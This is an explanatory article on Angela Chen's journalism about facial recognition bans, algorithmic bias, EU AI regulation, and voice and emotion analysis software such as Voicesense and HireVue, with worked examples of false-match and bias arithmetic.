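# Angela Chen's Reporting on Facial Recognition, Algorithmic Bias and AI Harms

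## Angela Chen's career and her articles on AI

Angela Chen is an American journalist and editor who has covered science, technology and the ethics of both. She was a staff reporter at The Wall Street Journal, then a science reporter at The Verge, a technology news site, and then a senior editor at MIT Technology Review. Her articles on AI, mostly from 2019 and early 2020, cover facial recognition (software that identifies people or confirms their identity by comparing images of their faces with stored ones), software that infers traits from voices and faces, and the people who sort and tag the examples AI systems learn from. She later became senior editor of the Ideas section at WIRED. She also wrote *Ace* (2020), a book on asexuality.

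### Career

Several journalists are named Angela Chen. This one uses the Twitter handle @chengela, which connects her 2018 conference speaker biography, her MIT Technology Review profile and her author page, *Angela Chen*, at the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation she wrote for in 2021. Smithsonian Magazine, which has also published her work, lists her specialties as bioethics, asexuality, technology and education.

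Chen had moved from the Journal to The Verge by 13 October 2018, when she spoke at a meeting of science writers, according to ScienceWriters' *Angela Chen* page. The Verge's *Angela Chen* page, which now lists her as a former reporter, mentions essays and criticism in the Paris Review and elsewhere, and a monthly column at the online magazine Catapult. AI was a small part of her work at the site. Of the ten pieces in The Verge's *Angela Chen* feed from 19 April to 30 May 2019, two deal with it. The rest cover subjects including rural obesity, marijuana law, the evidence behind parenting advice, and a brain region that responds to Pokémon in adults who played the games as children. In one of them, an interview with the artist Jenny Odell, Chen says she grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area, near Cupertino, and left about as soon as she could.

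Chen's subject narrowed at MIT Technology Review. The magazine's *Angela Chen* page lists her beat as ethics and policy, with a particular focus on "surveillance, labor, and disinformation". She published there from 5 September 2019 to at least 29 February 2020. Of ten headlines on the page from January and February 2020, five concern facial recognition, emotion recognition (software said to infer feelings or character from a face, voice or other signals) or European rules for AI. Two more concern MIT's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

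She returned to AI policy in spring 2021 with *It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center* (2021), an interview for the Böll Foundation about the European Union's draft AI law. The Green European Journal republished it three weeks later as *Automating Bias?* (2021), with an author note that describes her only as a journalist and editor.

### The articles

The table lists selected articles by Chen on AI, surveillance and the work behind them. It leaves out the rest of her science reporting.

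| Date | Outlet | Article | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2019 | The Verge | Why companies want to mine the secrets in your voice | Voice analysis | Reported feature |
| 13 May 2019 | The Verge | How Silicon Valley's successes are fueled by an underclass of "ghost workers" | Data labelling and other hidden online work | Edited interview with Mary L. Gray |
| 20 May 2019 | The Verge | Writer James Vlahos explains how voice computing will change the way we live | Voice assistants | Edited interview |
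| 5 September 2019 | MIT Technology Review | Most Americans are fine with cops using facial recognition on them | Public opinion on police use | Short news item |
| 4 October 2019 | MIT Technology Review | This is how you kick facial recognition out of your town | Local bans | Reported feature |
| 20 December 2019 | MIT Technology Review | This startup claims its deepfakes will protect your privacy | Altering faces in video to hide identity | Reported feature |
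| 17 January 2020 | MIT Technology Review | The EU might ban facial recognition in public for five years | Possible European ban | Short news item |
| 27 January 2020 | MIT Technology Review | 40 groups have called for a US moratorium on facial recognition technology | Campaign for a suspension | Short news item |
| 13 February 2020 | MIT Technology Review | China's coronavirus app could have unintended consequences | Tracking people's contact with virus carriers | Reported feature |
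| 14 February 2020 | MIT Technology Review | Emotion AI researchers say overblown claims give their work a bad name | Emotion recognition | Reported feature, with Karen Hao |
| 19 February 2020 | MIT Technology Review | The EU just released weakened guidelines for regulating artificial intelligence | European AI policy | Short news item |
| 29 February 2020 | MIT Technology Review | How coronavirus turned the "dystopian joke" of FaceID masks into a reality | Masks that can unlock a phone | Reported feature |
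| 29 April 2021 | Heinrich Böll Foundation | It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center | The EU's draft AI law | Interview with Sarah Chander |

Chen also wrote *Three threats posed by deepfakes that technology won't solve*, a feature on realistic fake video and audio made with AI. Her colleagues at MIT Technology Review also covered facial recognition, and readers can easily mistake their work for hers. According to the magazine's listing on the subject, for example, Karen Hao wrote the December 2019 story on a US government study of racial bias in facial recognition systems, and Charlotte Jee wrote a September 2019 story predicting American bans.

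### Reporting, interviewing and arguing

Most of these pieces are poor evidence of what Chen thinks, because a short news item reports what someone else has done, found or demanded. The headline about forty groups and a moratorium (a suspension of a technology's use until a review is done or rules exist) states the groups' demand, and it would read the same if the reporter disagreed with them. The headline on police use of facial recognition is about what most Americans accept. Pew Research Center had surveyed 4,272 US adults on that question in June 2019, and a report of their answers doesn't show the reporter's own opinion.

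Interviews are easier to misread because they present one person's argument at length under another person's byline. The title of the 2021 interview is a remark by Sarah Chander, then senior policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups. Chen wrote in her introduction that "civil rights groups" found the draft law too permissive, and she put one objection to Chander as a criticism she had seen, without saying whether she shared it. The republished version has the same questions and answers but credits the "article" to both women, which could lead a reader to think Chen shared Chander's argument.

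Chen's interview questions show what she thought worth asking, and occasionally one is really a statement. When the anthropologist Mary L. Gray told her that businesses ought to support the people who do their online piecework, Chen answered, "But companies aren't doing that." That sounds like agreement, though interviewers also say such things to draw out a fuller reply. She is much less guarded about books. She told the journalist David Epstein that she had loved his and had recommended it to several friends, but that opinion has no bearing on AI policy.

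A reported feature leaves more room for the writer's judgement, since the writer chooses, orders and connects the sources. The summary at the top of the deepfakes feature states in the article's own voice that social and legal solutions will have to deal with most of the harm. One of Chen's quoted sources, the University of Miami scholar Mary Anne Franks, supplied part of the case by explaining that existing laws on impersonation and defamation fit such videos badly. It is fair to attribute the article's conclusion to Chen, but with some caution, because editors often write or rework headlines and summaries.

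None of the pieces in the table is an opinion essay. By contrast, Hao made an appeal in her own name in the headline of a December 2019 piece listed by MIT Technology Review, "In 2020, let's stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something".

### Facial recognition and false matches

Facial recognition software first finds a face in the image. A neural network, a program trained on many example photographs, then turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. Two templates should be similar if the photographs show the same person and dissimilar otherwise. The software calculates a similarity score for the two templates and reports a match if the score passes a threshold that its maker or operator has chosen.

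That comparison has two uses. A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it compares one face with one record to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Police officers who have a picture of an unknown suspect need a search, in which the software compares one face with every record in a database and returns the closest candidates.

Either use can produce a false match, in which the software identifies two different people as the same person, or miss a true match. A stricter threshold yields fewer false matches but misses more true ones. A false match on a phone unlocks it for a stranger, while one in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

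Searching a database also creates more chances for error. Suppose each comparison has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match. On a phone, that risk is small. But if officers search a database of 500,000 people and the person they want is not in it, they should expect about five false matches (500,000 ÷ 100,000). If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^500,000, or about 99.3 percent. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the size of the search, and a low error rate in confirming identities does not make the same software safe for finding suspects.

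### How software comes to treat groups differently

Algorithmic bias is a system's tendency to make more errors, or worse decisions, for some groups of people than for others. An average across all groups can hide it. In a hypothetical example, a camera in a railway station compares passers-by with a police watchlist. One day, 20,000 people who are not on the list walk past, 18,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. The software wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 people in group A and 1 in 100 in group B.

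That makes 18 false matches in group A and 20 in group B, or 38 in all. People in group B are a tenth of the crowd but account for more than half of the false matches, and each of them faces ten times the risk of a wrongful stop that someone in group A does. The operator could still truthfully say that the system handled more than 99.8 percent of passers-by correctly.

Real products show differences like this. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, told Massachusetts legislators that her research had found large bias by skin type and gender in AI services from companies including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon (Buolamwini, 2019). She began that work after face software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. That software failed at the first step, finding a face, while much of the best-known evidence concerns software that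 guesses traits such as gender. Facial recognition systems may not all have the same error pattern, so each one needs its own test.

Quartz's *How to fix bias in AI* distinguishes two main causes of bias. One is a training set in which some groups are scarce or missing. A network trained on few faces from one group learns less about how to tell them apart, so it is more likely to give two of them similar templates. The other is a training set that accurately records past prejudice. If managers used to favour men, a program that learns from their decisions will probably favour men too, and adding more of the same records will not help. Quartz's main example is a recruitment algorithm that Amazon built and then abandoned.

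A program can pick up the pattern even if nobody gives it a person's sex or race. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) examines an example from HireVue, an American company that sells software for assessing job candidates. The software compares candidates with people who already do the job. Suppose the best performers in a technical support role tend to speak slowly, and slow speech is more common among men. A program that rewards slow speech will then tend to rank men higher, even though it was instructed only to find people who resemble good employees. The paper notes that HireVue did not specify how it would discover such a correlation.

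HireVue's product is an automated decision system, meaning software whose score or label helps decide how a person is treated. Lenders, insurers and courts also use such systems. MIT Technology Review reported that HireVue analysed video interviews, including word choice and facial movements, and gave each applicant an "employability score" to compare with other applicants' scores. Critics feared that disabled applicants and non-native English speakers would get lower scores. Most vendors would not release their data or explain their algorithms, which made bias hard to prove and was part of the reason there had been no major lawsuits. An Illinois law required employers to tell applicants about the software and get their consent, but it is hard for an applicant who wants the job to refuse.

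After the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer protection agency, the company said in January 2021 that it would stop relying on facial analysis (EPIC, 2021). Other vendors have since faced lawsuits. DeRose (2026) describes one against Workday, which argued that its tools do not make the final hiring decision and do not disproportionately harm any group of applicants. The first argument is weaker than it sounds because a low score can still end someone's chances, since a recruiter may never open the applications at the bottom of a ranking. In a separate case, a plaintiff accuses Eightfold AI of compiling secret "dossiers" on applicants without giving them the rights to consent and correction that come with a credit report.

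Chander told Chen that talk of bias can obscure the larger problem, and gave the example of predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur or who may commit it. She argued that no technical adjustment or better dataset would prevent discriminatory results, because such software operates within existing racial and class inequality. Many people believe, by contrast, that developers can stop the over-policing of poor and racialised communities by removing the bias. Chander said governments should ban the software.

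## Facial recognition: city bans, a proposed US moratorium and EU rules

San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed similar bans that summer. Chen (2019) reported in *This is how you kick facial recognition out of your town* that by autumn there was a growing movement to get the technology out of schools, parks and private businesses too.

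### Bans by cities

One of Chen's sources, Mutale Nkonde, an AI policy adviser and Harvard fellow, thought in October that a federal ban was unlikely, whether it covered the police or companies. She said Washington does not favour anything that "seems to undermine business or innovation", as quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019). She had sounded more hopeful in September, when she told a conference audience that bans would soon move from cities to states and then to the federal government, according to Biometric Update's *AI policy advisor says facial recognition bans could spread to states*. Her October forecast has proved more accurate. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a federal moratorium, but Congress did not pass it, and cities and states still set most restrictions.

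A city can restrict facial recognition more easily in its own agencies than in private businesses, because the council can tell agencies what they may buy, while businesses may resist regulation. After San Francisco's vote, MIT Technology Review noted that drones offered a precedent, as many cities had restricted police use of them but done little about commercial use.

Portland, Oregon, did both in September 2020, when its council voted unanimously for two ordinances, according to a city press release. One took effect immediately and stopped city bureaus from acquiring or using facial recognition, except for a few purposes such as unlocking a work phone or hiding someone's identity in a recording before its release. The other took effect on 1 January 2021 and barred private entities from using the technology in places open to the public, including shops, restaurants and entertainment venues.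 It did not cover homes, private clubs or religious organisations. Councillors dropped a proposed exemption for airlines working with US border officials but kept one for Portland's public schools, VentureBeat reported, so the ban covered the businesses in Chen's article but not the schools.

Portland's politicians gave different reasons for the city's ban. Mayor Ted Wheeler said the ordinances were necessary until developers produced technology that did not discriminate, which implies that the ban could end if the software improved. Commissioner Jo Ann Hardesty also objected to companies making money by stripping away people's privacy, which more accurate software would not address.

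Few places copied the private-sector ban. In June 2021, Baltimore became the second to adopt one, according to Campus Safety's *Campuses, Law Enforcement Reckon with Facial Recognition Bans*, but its council exempted access control and security systems. Only three local governments considered bans of any kind that year.

### The forty groups' letter and Clearview AI

The headline of Chen's 27 January 2020 item said that 40 groups were calling for a US moratorium on facial recognition. In their letter, EPIC (2020) and the other groups asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that advises the federal government, to recommend that federal agencies suspend their use of the technology. This request was more limited than the headline suggested, since the board could not order a suspension and a suspension by federal agencies would not have bound city police.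 The signatories included the racial justice group Color of Change, the Council on American-Islamic Relations and the National Center for Transgender Equality.

The groups wrote their letter just after news broke about Clearview AI, a company that had copied more than three billion images from websites and social networks. A police officer could upload a photograph of a stranger to its app and get back other pictures of that person, with links to their sources. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had access, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2020), a digital rights group that signed the letter. CPO Magazine reported that the groups were concerned, among other things, that some New York agencies used the app with no public oversight and that some officers ran it on their own phones without their department's permission.

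This was good evidence that police use had grown faster than supervision, since a department cannot check searches it does not know about. It was weaker evidence for the requested federal suspension, because many of those officers worked for local forces that the suspension would not have covered.

The groups made two arguments. One was that the software makes more false matches for people of color, so they are more likely to face suspicion for something they did not do. The other was that even a system that never made a mistake would let a government secretly find out who had attended a protest or visited a clinic. The groups explicitly gave this surveillance argument more weight. They did not believe that "improved accuracy of facial recognition would justify further deployment", and called bias an additional reason for a moratorium.

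Better accuracy can therefore answer only the argument about errors, and may not fully answer that. Suppose a program makes one false match in every million comparisons of white faces and 100 in every million comparisons of Black faces. If its developer cuts both rates by 90 percent, there are far fewer false matches, but a Black person still faces a hundred times the risk. The developer would also have to close that gap. Doing both would strengthen the argument about surveillance, because a system that identifies everyone correctly is a better tool for following them. More than 40 groups made this point to President Joe Biden in February 2021. IAPP's *Advocacy groups urge Biden to ban facial recognition* (2021) quotes them as saying that "even if the technology worked perfectly", it would make mass tracking easier.

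The distinction matters for lawmaking. After San Francisco's ban, MIT Technology Review quoted a prediction that companies would lobby for an accuracy threshold, which would permit any system whose maker can show that its error rate is low enough. Such a rule could satisfy Wheeler but would give the forty groups very little of what they asked for.

### How unequal the errors are

The groups took their main error figure from a December 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. According to Biometric Update's summary of their letter, the groups wrote that false matches in the study were up to 100 times more likely for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The study supports that figure as the top of a range. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, and when the software compared one face with one record, the gap was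 often a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the algorithm.

The results were more mixed for searches of a whole database, which is what police usually run. NIST found higher false match rates for African American women, but not with every algorithm, and the algorithms with the smallest gaps were also among the most accurate. This fits the counterclaim, published in The Crime Report, that accurate algorithms "did not display a significant demographic bias". Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data is one cause of such gaps, and one that developers can address.

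NIST continues to test algorithms and publishes each one's false match rates by sex, age and region of birth. Products still differ widely, so a police force has to look up the results for its own software instead of relying on the hundredfold figure or the industry's best result.

NIST's 2019 study used official photographs, such as mugshots and visa pictures, and no surveillance video, but an investigator may have only a dim, angled frame from a shop camera. The outcome also depends on what police do with a match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a search wrongly linked his driving licence photograph to footage of a shop theft. A stricter match threshold or a detective checking where Williams had been might have prevented the arrest.

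A year later, the ACLU's *Coalition letter requesting federal moratorium on facial recognition* (2021) cited several such arrests of Black men. This time campaigners also asked the government to stop states and cities from spending federal money on the technology, which would have put pressure on local police, whom the 2020 request had left out.

### The case for police use

Police say the technology solves serious crimes. PBS's *States push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021), an Associated Press report, credited it with helping agencies across the US solve homicides and catch human traffickers. Such cases show that a search can produce a useful lead, but not how many of the crimes would have gone unsolved without it or how many innocent people the police looked into along the way.

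Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an industry-backed think tank, was one of the most quoted opponents of San Francisco's ban. He wanted officers to be able to look for missing elderly people and trafficking victims, and to identify a suspect quickly after a terrorist attack. In remarks that ITIF (2019) republished, he proposed "safeguards on the use of technology rather than prohibitions". He added that the software costs less than doing the same work by hand. That saving benefits police forces but worries opponents of facial recognition, because the cost of paying people to watch has been one limit on government surveillance.

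Public opinion gives Castro some support. The Pew survey that Chen covered in September 2019 found most Americans comfortable with police use, and the Security Industry Association cites an August 2020 poll with similar results on its *Issue* page. The association represents companies that sell security products, so Pew's finding is stronger evidence.

Much of the disagreement is about whether police would obey safeguards. The officers who used Clearview without permission are evidence that some would not. There is contrary evidence from Massachusetts, which began requiring police to get a court order before matching a suspect's image against databases such as the driving licence registry. Kade Crockford of the state's American Civil Liberties Union told The Daily Dot that police had "basically stopped using the technology". Crockford also said that police routinely break laws, and wanted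 the rule to cover other government agencies. Still, if the requirement did stop most searches, it had nearly the same effect as a ban, and officers may not have needed those searches much. But a campaigner's impression is weak evidence for either conclusion.

New Orleans, Virginia and California, by contrast, loosened their restrictions after police departments pointed to a rise in violent crime, according to Motif. New Orleans repealed its ban on using facial recognition in criminal investigations. California's ban on the technology in police body cameras was written to last three years, and legislators let it lapse at the beginning of 2023. If a moratorium ends before anyone writes permanent rules, police can use the technology as they did before.

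### A contact-tracking app and a printed mask

Two of Chen's February 2020 articles were related to the coronavirus outbreak. On 13 February she wrote about a Chinese "close contact detector", an app that told people whether they had been near someone with a confirmed or suspected infection. The Next Web's *Chinese government rolls out coronavirus ‘close contact detector’ app* (2020) explained that users scanned a code, entered their name and identity number, and could check up to three identity numbers. The app advised anyone at risk to stay at home or contact the health authorities.

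The app raised the forty groups' worry about surveillance without needing to recognise faces. In a passage reproduced in TheBlaze's *China's coronavirus contact tracker app could lead to forced quarantine*, Chen drew on the anthropologist Christos Lynteris, who feared that people would use the information to expose and shame others for contacts they might not know about. Perfectly accurate records would have made such exposure easier. Residents of Wuhan, where the outbreak began, were already pariahs, and the authorities had offered bounties to find them.

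By April, local authorities across China had gone beyond advice and were relying on another app, Health Code, to decide whom to quarantine (Human Rights Watch, 2020). This made Health Code an automated decision system, with much more direct consequences than gossip.

In a lighter article on 29 February, Chen covered masks printed with the wearer's own face, which thousands of people had ordered to unlock their phones during an outbreak. The article's summary in MIT Technology Review called this a viral art project that also worked against surveillance. The two uses are compatible, since a good enough print of the owner's face might unlock a phone and a print of someone else's could mislead a camera used to identify passersby.

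### The EU's proposed ban and the AI Act

When EPIC announced the forty groups' letter, it noted that European leaders seemed to be considering a suspension of their own. Chen had reported on that ten days earlier, on 17 January 2020. She relied on a leaked draft of a European Commission white paper, a policy document that the EU's executive publishes before it proposes a law. Officials described a ban on public and private use of facial recognition in public spaces for "three to five years" while experts worked out how to assess its effects, according to infolaw's *Divergence from EU*. They expected to make exceptions for research and security, as TechSpot's *The European Union considering temporary facial recognition ban* noted. The security exception could have allowed much of the police use that campaigners most wanted to stop.

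Unlike most of Chen's short news items, this one took a side. Mind Matters' *EU Mulls Five-Year Ban on Facial Recognition* (2020) quoted the passage "Is a temporary ban a good idea? Yes". Chen reasoned that everyone from police forces to supermarkets was quickly adopting the technology, and that assessing it first was safer than "undoing what has already been done". Her argument supports a pause as a precaution and does not commit her to a view on a permanent ban.

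The pause was less likely than her headline suggested. Drozdiak (2020) reported that same morning, in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*, that it was not among the three options officials recommended. The Commission wrote in the draft that a ban "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology" and that it would rather apply existing data protection law. By 12 February, a newer draft no longer included the idea, according to The Next Web's *Oh great, the EU has ditched its facial recognition ban* (2020).

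The Commission published the final version on 19 February, and Chen described it that day in MIT Technology Review as "weakened guidelines". She wrote that the earlier draft had suggested a five-year moratorium, while the new one called only for a "broad European debate". Technology's Legal Edge (2020), a law blog, also found that the Commission had dropped the ban and relied instead on existing law, which allows remote identification by face only when it is justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards. But Chen left out that officials had never recommended the moratorium, so on facial recognition the Commission gave up less than "weakened" implies.

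Michael Veale, a digital policy lecturer at University College London, told Chen that the European Commission often makes its early drafts bolder than its final papers for tactical reasons, but he was still disappointed. Frederike Kaltheuner, a tech policy fellow at Mozilla, objected that the proposed requirements covered only "high-risk" technologies and would miss advertising technology. Chen didn't quote anyone who defended the paper.

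The stated aims of the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) were to promote the uptake of AI and address its risks. It listed better tools for law enforcement, with safeguards for rights, among AI's benefits. Critics thought it balanced the two aims poorly. AlgorithmWatch complained in *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule* that the Commission valued regulation only as a way to make people trust AI and seemed unwilling to prohibit anything.

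The idea of a ban came back within sixteen months. In April 2021, the Commission proposed its AI law with strict safeguards on facial recognition. Meyer (2021), in *Europe’s privacy regulators call for a ban on facial recognition*, reported that in June the regulators called for a full ban on systems that monitor people in any publicly accessible space, including shops and stadiums.

In 2024 the EU adopted a narrower ban in its AI Act, which prohibits police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other biometric data. Police may still do so to search for particular missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve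 each use in advance. The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, as Clearview did, or from security cameras. It regulates emotion recognition separately.

These prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act sets lighter rules for searches of recorded footage, which it treats as high-risk. Villegas Bravo (2024), in *Summary*, says this tier carries mandatory safeguards and legal liabilities. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and member states agreed to delay them after businesses and policymakers complained about competitiveness, according to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*.

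The Act is stricter than the pause Chen endorsed in that its prohibitions do not expire. But it is looser on private companies, which the leaked draft would have covered, because its ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement. A supermarket that wants to use facial recognition on its customers still has to comply with the EU's data protection law, as it did in 2020.

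## Software that judges people by voice and face

Six months before she reported on public support for police facial recognition, Chen wrote about software that supposedly does more than identify people. In The Verge's *Why companies want to mine the secrets in your voice* (March 2019), she described companies that infer health, personality or future behaviour from how someone speaks. A year later, she and Karen Hao examined software that supposedly reads feelings, often from a face.

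### What a voice can predict

Voice analysis measures features such as tone, speed, emphasis and pauses, not what people say. Chen explained that developers usually collect recordings from two groups, such as people with and without anxiety, and label each recording with its group. An algorithm learns which patterns of speech separate the groups, then uses them to sort new speakers.

Louis-Philippe Morency, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Chen that in some early research, people with soft, breathy voices were more likely to attempt suicide again than people with tense or angry ones. The software usually relies on a combination of features too complex for a human listener to pick out, which makes it hard for people to challenge its conclusions about them.

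Chen's medical example was CompanionMx, a monitoring system for people with mental health conditions. Patients record audio diaries in an app. The software analyses the diaries along with call logs and location data, scores each patient on depressed mood, diminished interest, avoidance and fatigue, and shows changes in the scores to the patient and doctor. David Ahern, who directs a digital health program at Brigham and Women's Hospital, said people can slip back into depression at home without realising it, and a sensor in their pocket could act as an early-warning system.

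The evidence for this was promising but thin. The company's chief executive said it had tested the product with more than 1,500 patients, and that 95 percent of patients in pilot studies recorded a diary at least once a week. The diary figure measures whether patients used the app, not whether it prevented relapses. Published results suggested that the technology could predict symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, though Chen noted that it needed further validation. Ahern, who was helping to lead a clinical trial of the product, said it was still unclear which part helped most.

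Voicesense, an Israeli company, had much broader commercial plans. Its chief executive, Yoav Degani, told Chen it could produce "a complete personality profile" and predict loan defaults, insurance claims and which employees would quit. He said the software measured more than 200 parameters a second and worked in many languages. The software was still at the pilot stage.

### Voicesense's figures

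Degani gave Chen results from two tests. In the first, a large European bank supplied recordings of a few thousand debtors and already knew which had defaulted. Voicesense sorted the recordings into low, medium and high risk. In one analysis, 6 percent of the people it rated low risk had defaulted, compared with 27 percent of those it rated high risk. In the second test, on temporary employees, 13 percent of the low-risk group left their jobs, compared with 39 percent of the high-risk group.

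The bank's high-risk debtors were therefore 4.5 times as likely to have defaulted as its low-risk ones. But 73 of every 100 people rated high risk had not defaulted, and 61 of every 100 high-risk employees stayed. A bank that refused everyone in such a group would turn away almost three reliable borrowers for each defaulter it avoided. It could still make money this way, and so have reason to buy the score, if an average default cost it more than 2.7 times what it earned on a good loan (73 ÷ 27).

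Chen's article doesn't give the size of each group, which greatly affects how useful the software appears. If the low-risk group had 2,000 people and the high-risk group 300, there would have been 120 defaulters in the low-risk group and only 81 in the high-risk one, so the software would have rated more defaulters safe than risky. If each group had 1,000 people, the numbers would have been 60 and 270, and the software would look far more useful.

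Degani's figures also lacked a comparison with the bank's ordinary credit records, which might have predicted defaults just as well. If some recordings were made after a borrower had fallen behind on payments, the software may have picked up the stress of being in debt, which would not help a bank decide whom to lend to. The figures included no results by sex, age, accent or ethnicity, so the mistaken high-risk ratings could have fallen mostly on one group. They came from the company selling the product, with no independent test.

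### Accuracy, discrimination and consent

The three outside experts in the article differed mainly in what worried them. Satrajit Ghosh, an MIT research scientist interested in voice analysis for mental health, thought Voicesense's applications were plausible and saw no red flags. But he would not accept a company's claim until it had tested the software on enough people from a diverse enough population.

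Robert D'Ovidio, a criminology professor at Drexel University, was concerned about discrimination that better testing would not prevent. He imagined a mortgage company that uses a caller's voice to detect a higher risk of heart disease, then treats the caller as a worse borrower because they may die sooner. That decision could be discriminatory even if the prediction were perfectly accurate. He wanted companies to at least tell people when they use such software, and he expected consumer protection laws to follow.

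Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, pointed out that a few states, including Illinois, already had laws protecting biometric data, which includes voice. He thought bias was endemic to machine learning, whether a program analyses voices or résumés. People object more strongly to voice and face software partly because voices and faces are so personal, but a biased résumé filter can just as easily deny someone a job.

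Later research has added to concerns about privacy. The speech researcher Tom Bäckström told Nautilus that speech carries information about a person's health, cultural background and education without the speaker realising it. He and his colleagues reviewed the risks of recording technology, including profiling by companies, and are developing protections. His point also suggests that a program could predict loan defaults without measuring a borrower's reliability, by detecting signs of education or background, which are related to income, and giving lower scores to everyone who sounds poor.

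Joseph Turow, who has written a book on voice profiling, told Marketplace (2021) that research into detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech was important, but that voice profiling "should be banned from marketing". One of his fears was a society that judges immigrants by where they sound like they come from.

### Why emotion researchers wanted regulation

On 14 February 2020, Chen and Hao reported in *Emotion AI researchers say overblown claims give their work a bad name* that many researchers thought companies were co-opting their work for products with a shaky scientific basis. These researchers use facial movements, voice and other signals to interpret human expressions. One of them, Elisabeth André of the University of Augsburg, said no serious researcher would claim to know what people are thinking from the movements of their facial muscles, according to Curry (2020) in *Emotion AI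 Researchers Question Accuracy, Call For Regulation*.

Meredith Whittaker, co-director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, distinguished research from commercial use. She objected to the "unregulated, unvalidated, scientifically unfounded deployment" of the technology by companies, whose claims could determine people's access to resources. AI Now had called for a ban on emotion recognition in high-stakes decisions. Nuria Oliver, chief data scientist at the research group DataPop Alliance, wanted a system closer to the certification of food and medicines, which requires a product to be safe and do what its maker claims.

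According to Chen and Hao's subheading, a lack of regulation was bad for the field as well as for consumers. Without anything like Oliver's certification, employers and the public have no easy way to tell whether a product was developed carefully, so one company's exaggerated claims can discredit everyone in the field. The argument is reasonable, although researchers also have an interest in blaming companies for their field's poor reputation.

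Certification would at least require agreement on what counts as a correct answer. Voicesense could check its predictions against whether people had defaulted. But a developer training software to recognise anger needs examples that someone has labelled "angry", and the label may only record what an observer thought a face showed. Edward Kang said in an interview with NYU Steinhardt that there was no scientific consensus on what an emotion is. It could be a physiological response, a private feeling or several things at once.

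### The dispute over facial expressions

Much of the commercial software depends on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that a few basic emotions have facial expressions that people everywhere understand. He originally listed anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and later added contempt. In July 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues challenged this view in a review of the evidence. According to a summary by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, the review found insurmountable difficulties in reliably inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces.

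Part of the problem is that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face. According to Research Live's *The limit of reading facial movements*, angry people scowl less than 30 percent of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* explained that people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration or a stomach ache.

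Software that detects every scowl perfectly could still misjudge who is angry, so a better camera wouldn't help. Suppose the software analyzes 1,000 people, 100 of whom are angry, and labels everyone who scowls as angry. If 30 percent of the angry people scowl, along with 10 percent of the other 900, it would label 120 people as angry. It would be wrong about 90 of them, or three in four, and would miss 70 of the 100 people who were angry.

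Cultural differences add to the difficulty. In a 2018 study that Research Live described, people from the US, China, India, Japan and Korea heard descriptions of 22 emotional situations and acted out the feelings. Only half of their expressive behaviour was the same across all five cultures. Another study, reported by Scientific American, found that Westerners and East Asians had similar ideas of how a face shows pain but different ideas of how it shows pleasure.

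The psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, with two colleagues, argued that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful, even if they do not match six emotion categories one to one. They proposed studying the face together with the voice, head and body. This approach may lead to better software, but it offers little support for products that name an emotion from the face alone. Ekman now believes that emotion recognition seriously threatens privacy and needs heavy regulation, according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*.

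### The complaint against HireVue

Chen and Hao's main example of a commercial product was HireVue, whose software scored job applicants' video interviews. They wrote that no strong, peer-reviewed studies had proved that posture or facial expressions could help pick the best workers. This objection applies even if the software never names an emotion. A program could look for direct links between facial movements and job performance, much as Voicesense did with voices and defaults, but its maker would still have to show that the predictions worked.

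On 6 November 2019, EPIC filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accusing HireVue of deceptive and unfair practices. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company said that facial expressions made up 10 to 30 percent of a candidate's score and language made up the rest. Candidates could not see their scores or learn how the software had produced them. EPIC argued that candidates could not reasonably avoid the harm because hundreds of major employers used HireVue.

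The charge of deception depended on the definition of facial recognition. HireVue denied using it, which may well have been true if the term covers only software that identifies people. But EPIC relied on a broader definition from the FTC, which includes software that analyses a face to predict expression or emotion. The charge of unfairness is more important, because calling the software something else doesn't help an applicant it marks down.

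MIT Technology Review covered the complaint the next day under the headline "The AI hiring industry is under scrutiny—but it'll be hard to fix". No confirmed byline shows that Chen wrote it, though the subject fits her beat. The item reported that more than 100 companies had used the software on over a million applicants. The FTC had received the complaint but hadn't said whether it would pursue it, and still hadn't when Chen and Hao's article appeared three months later.

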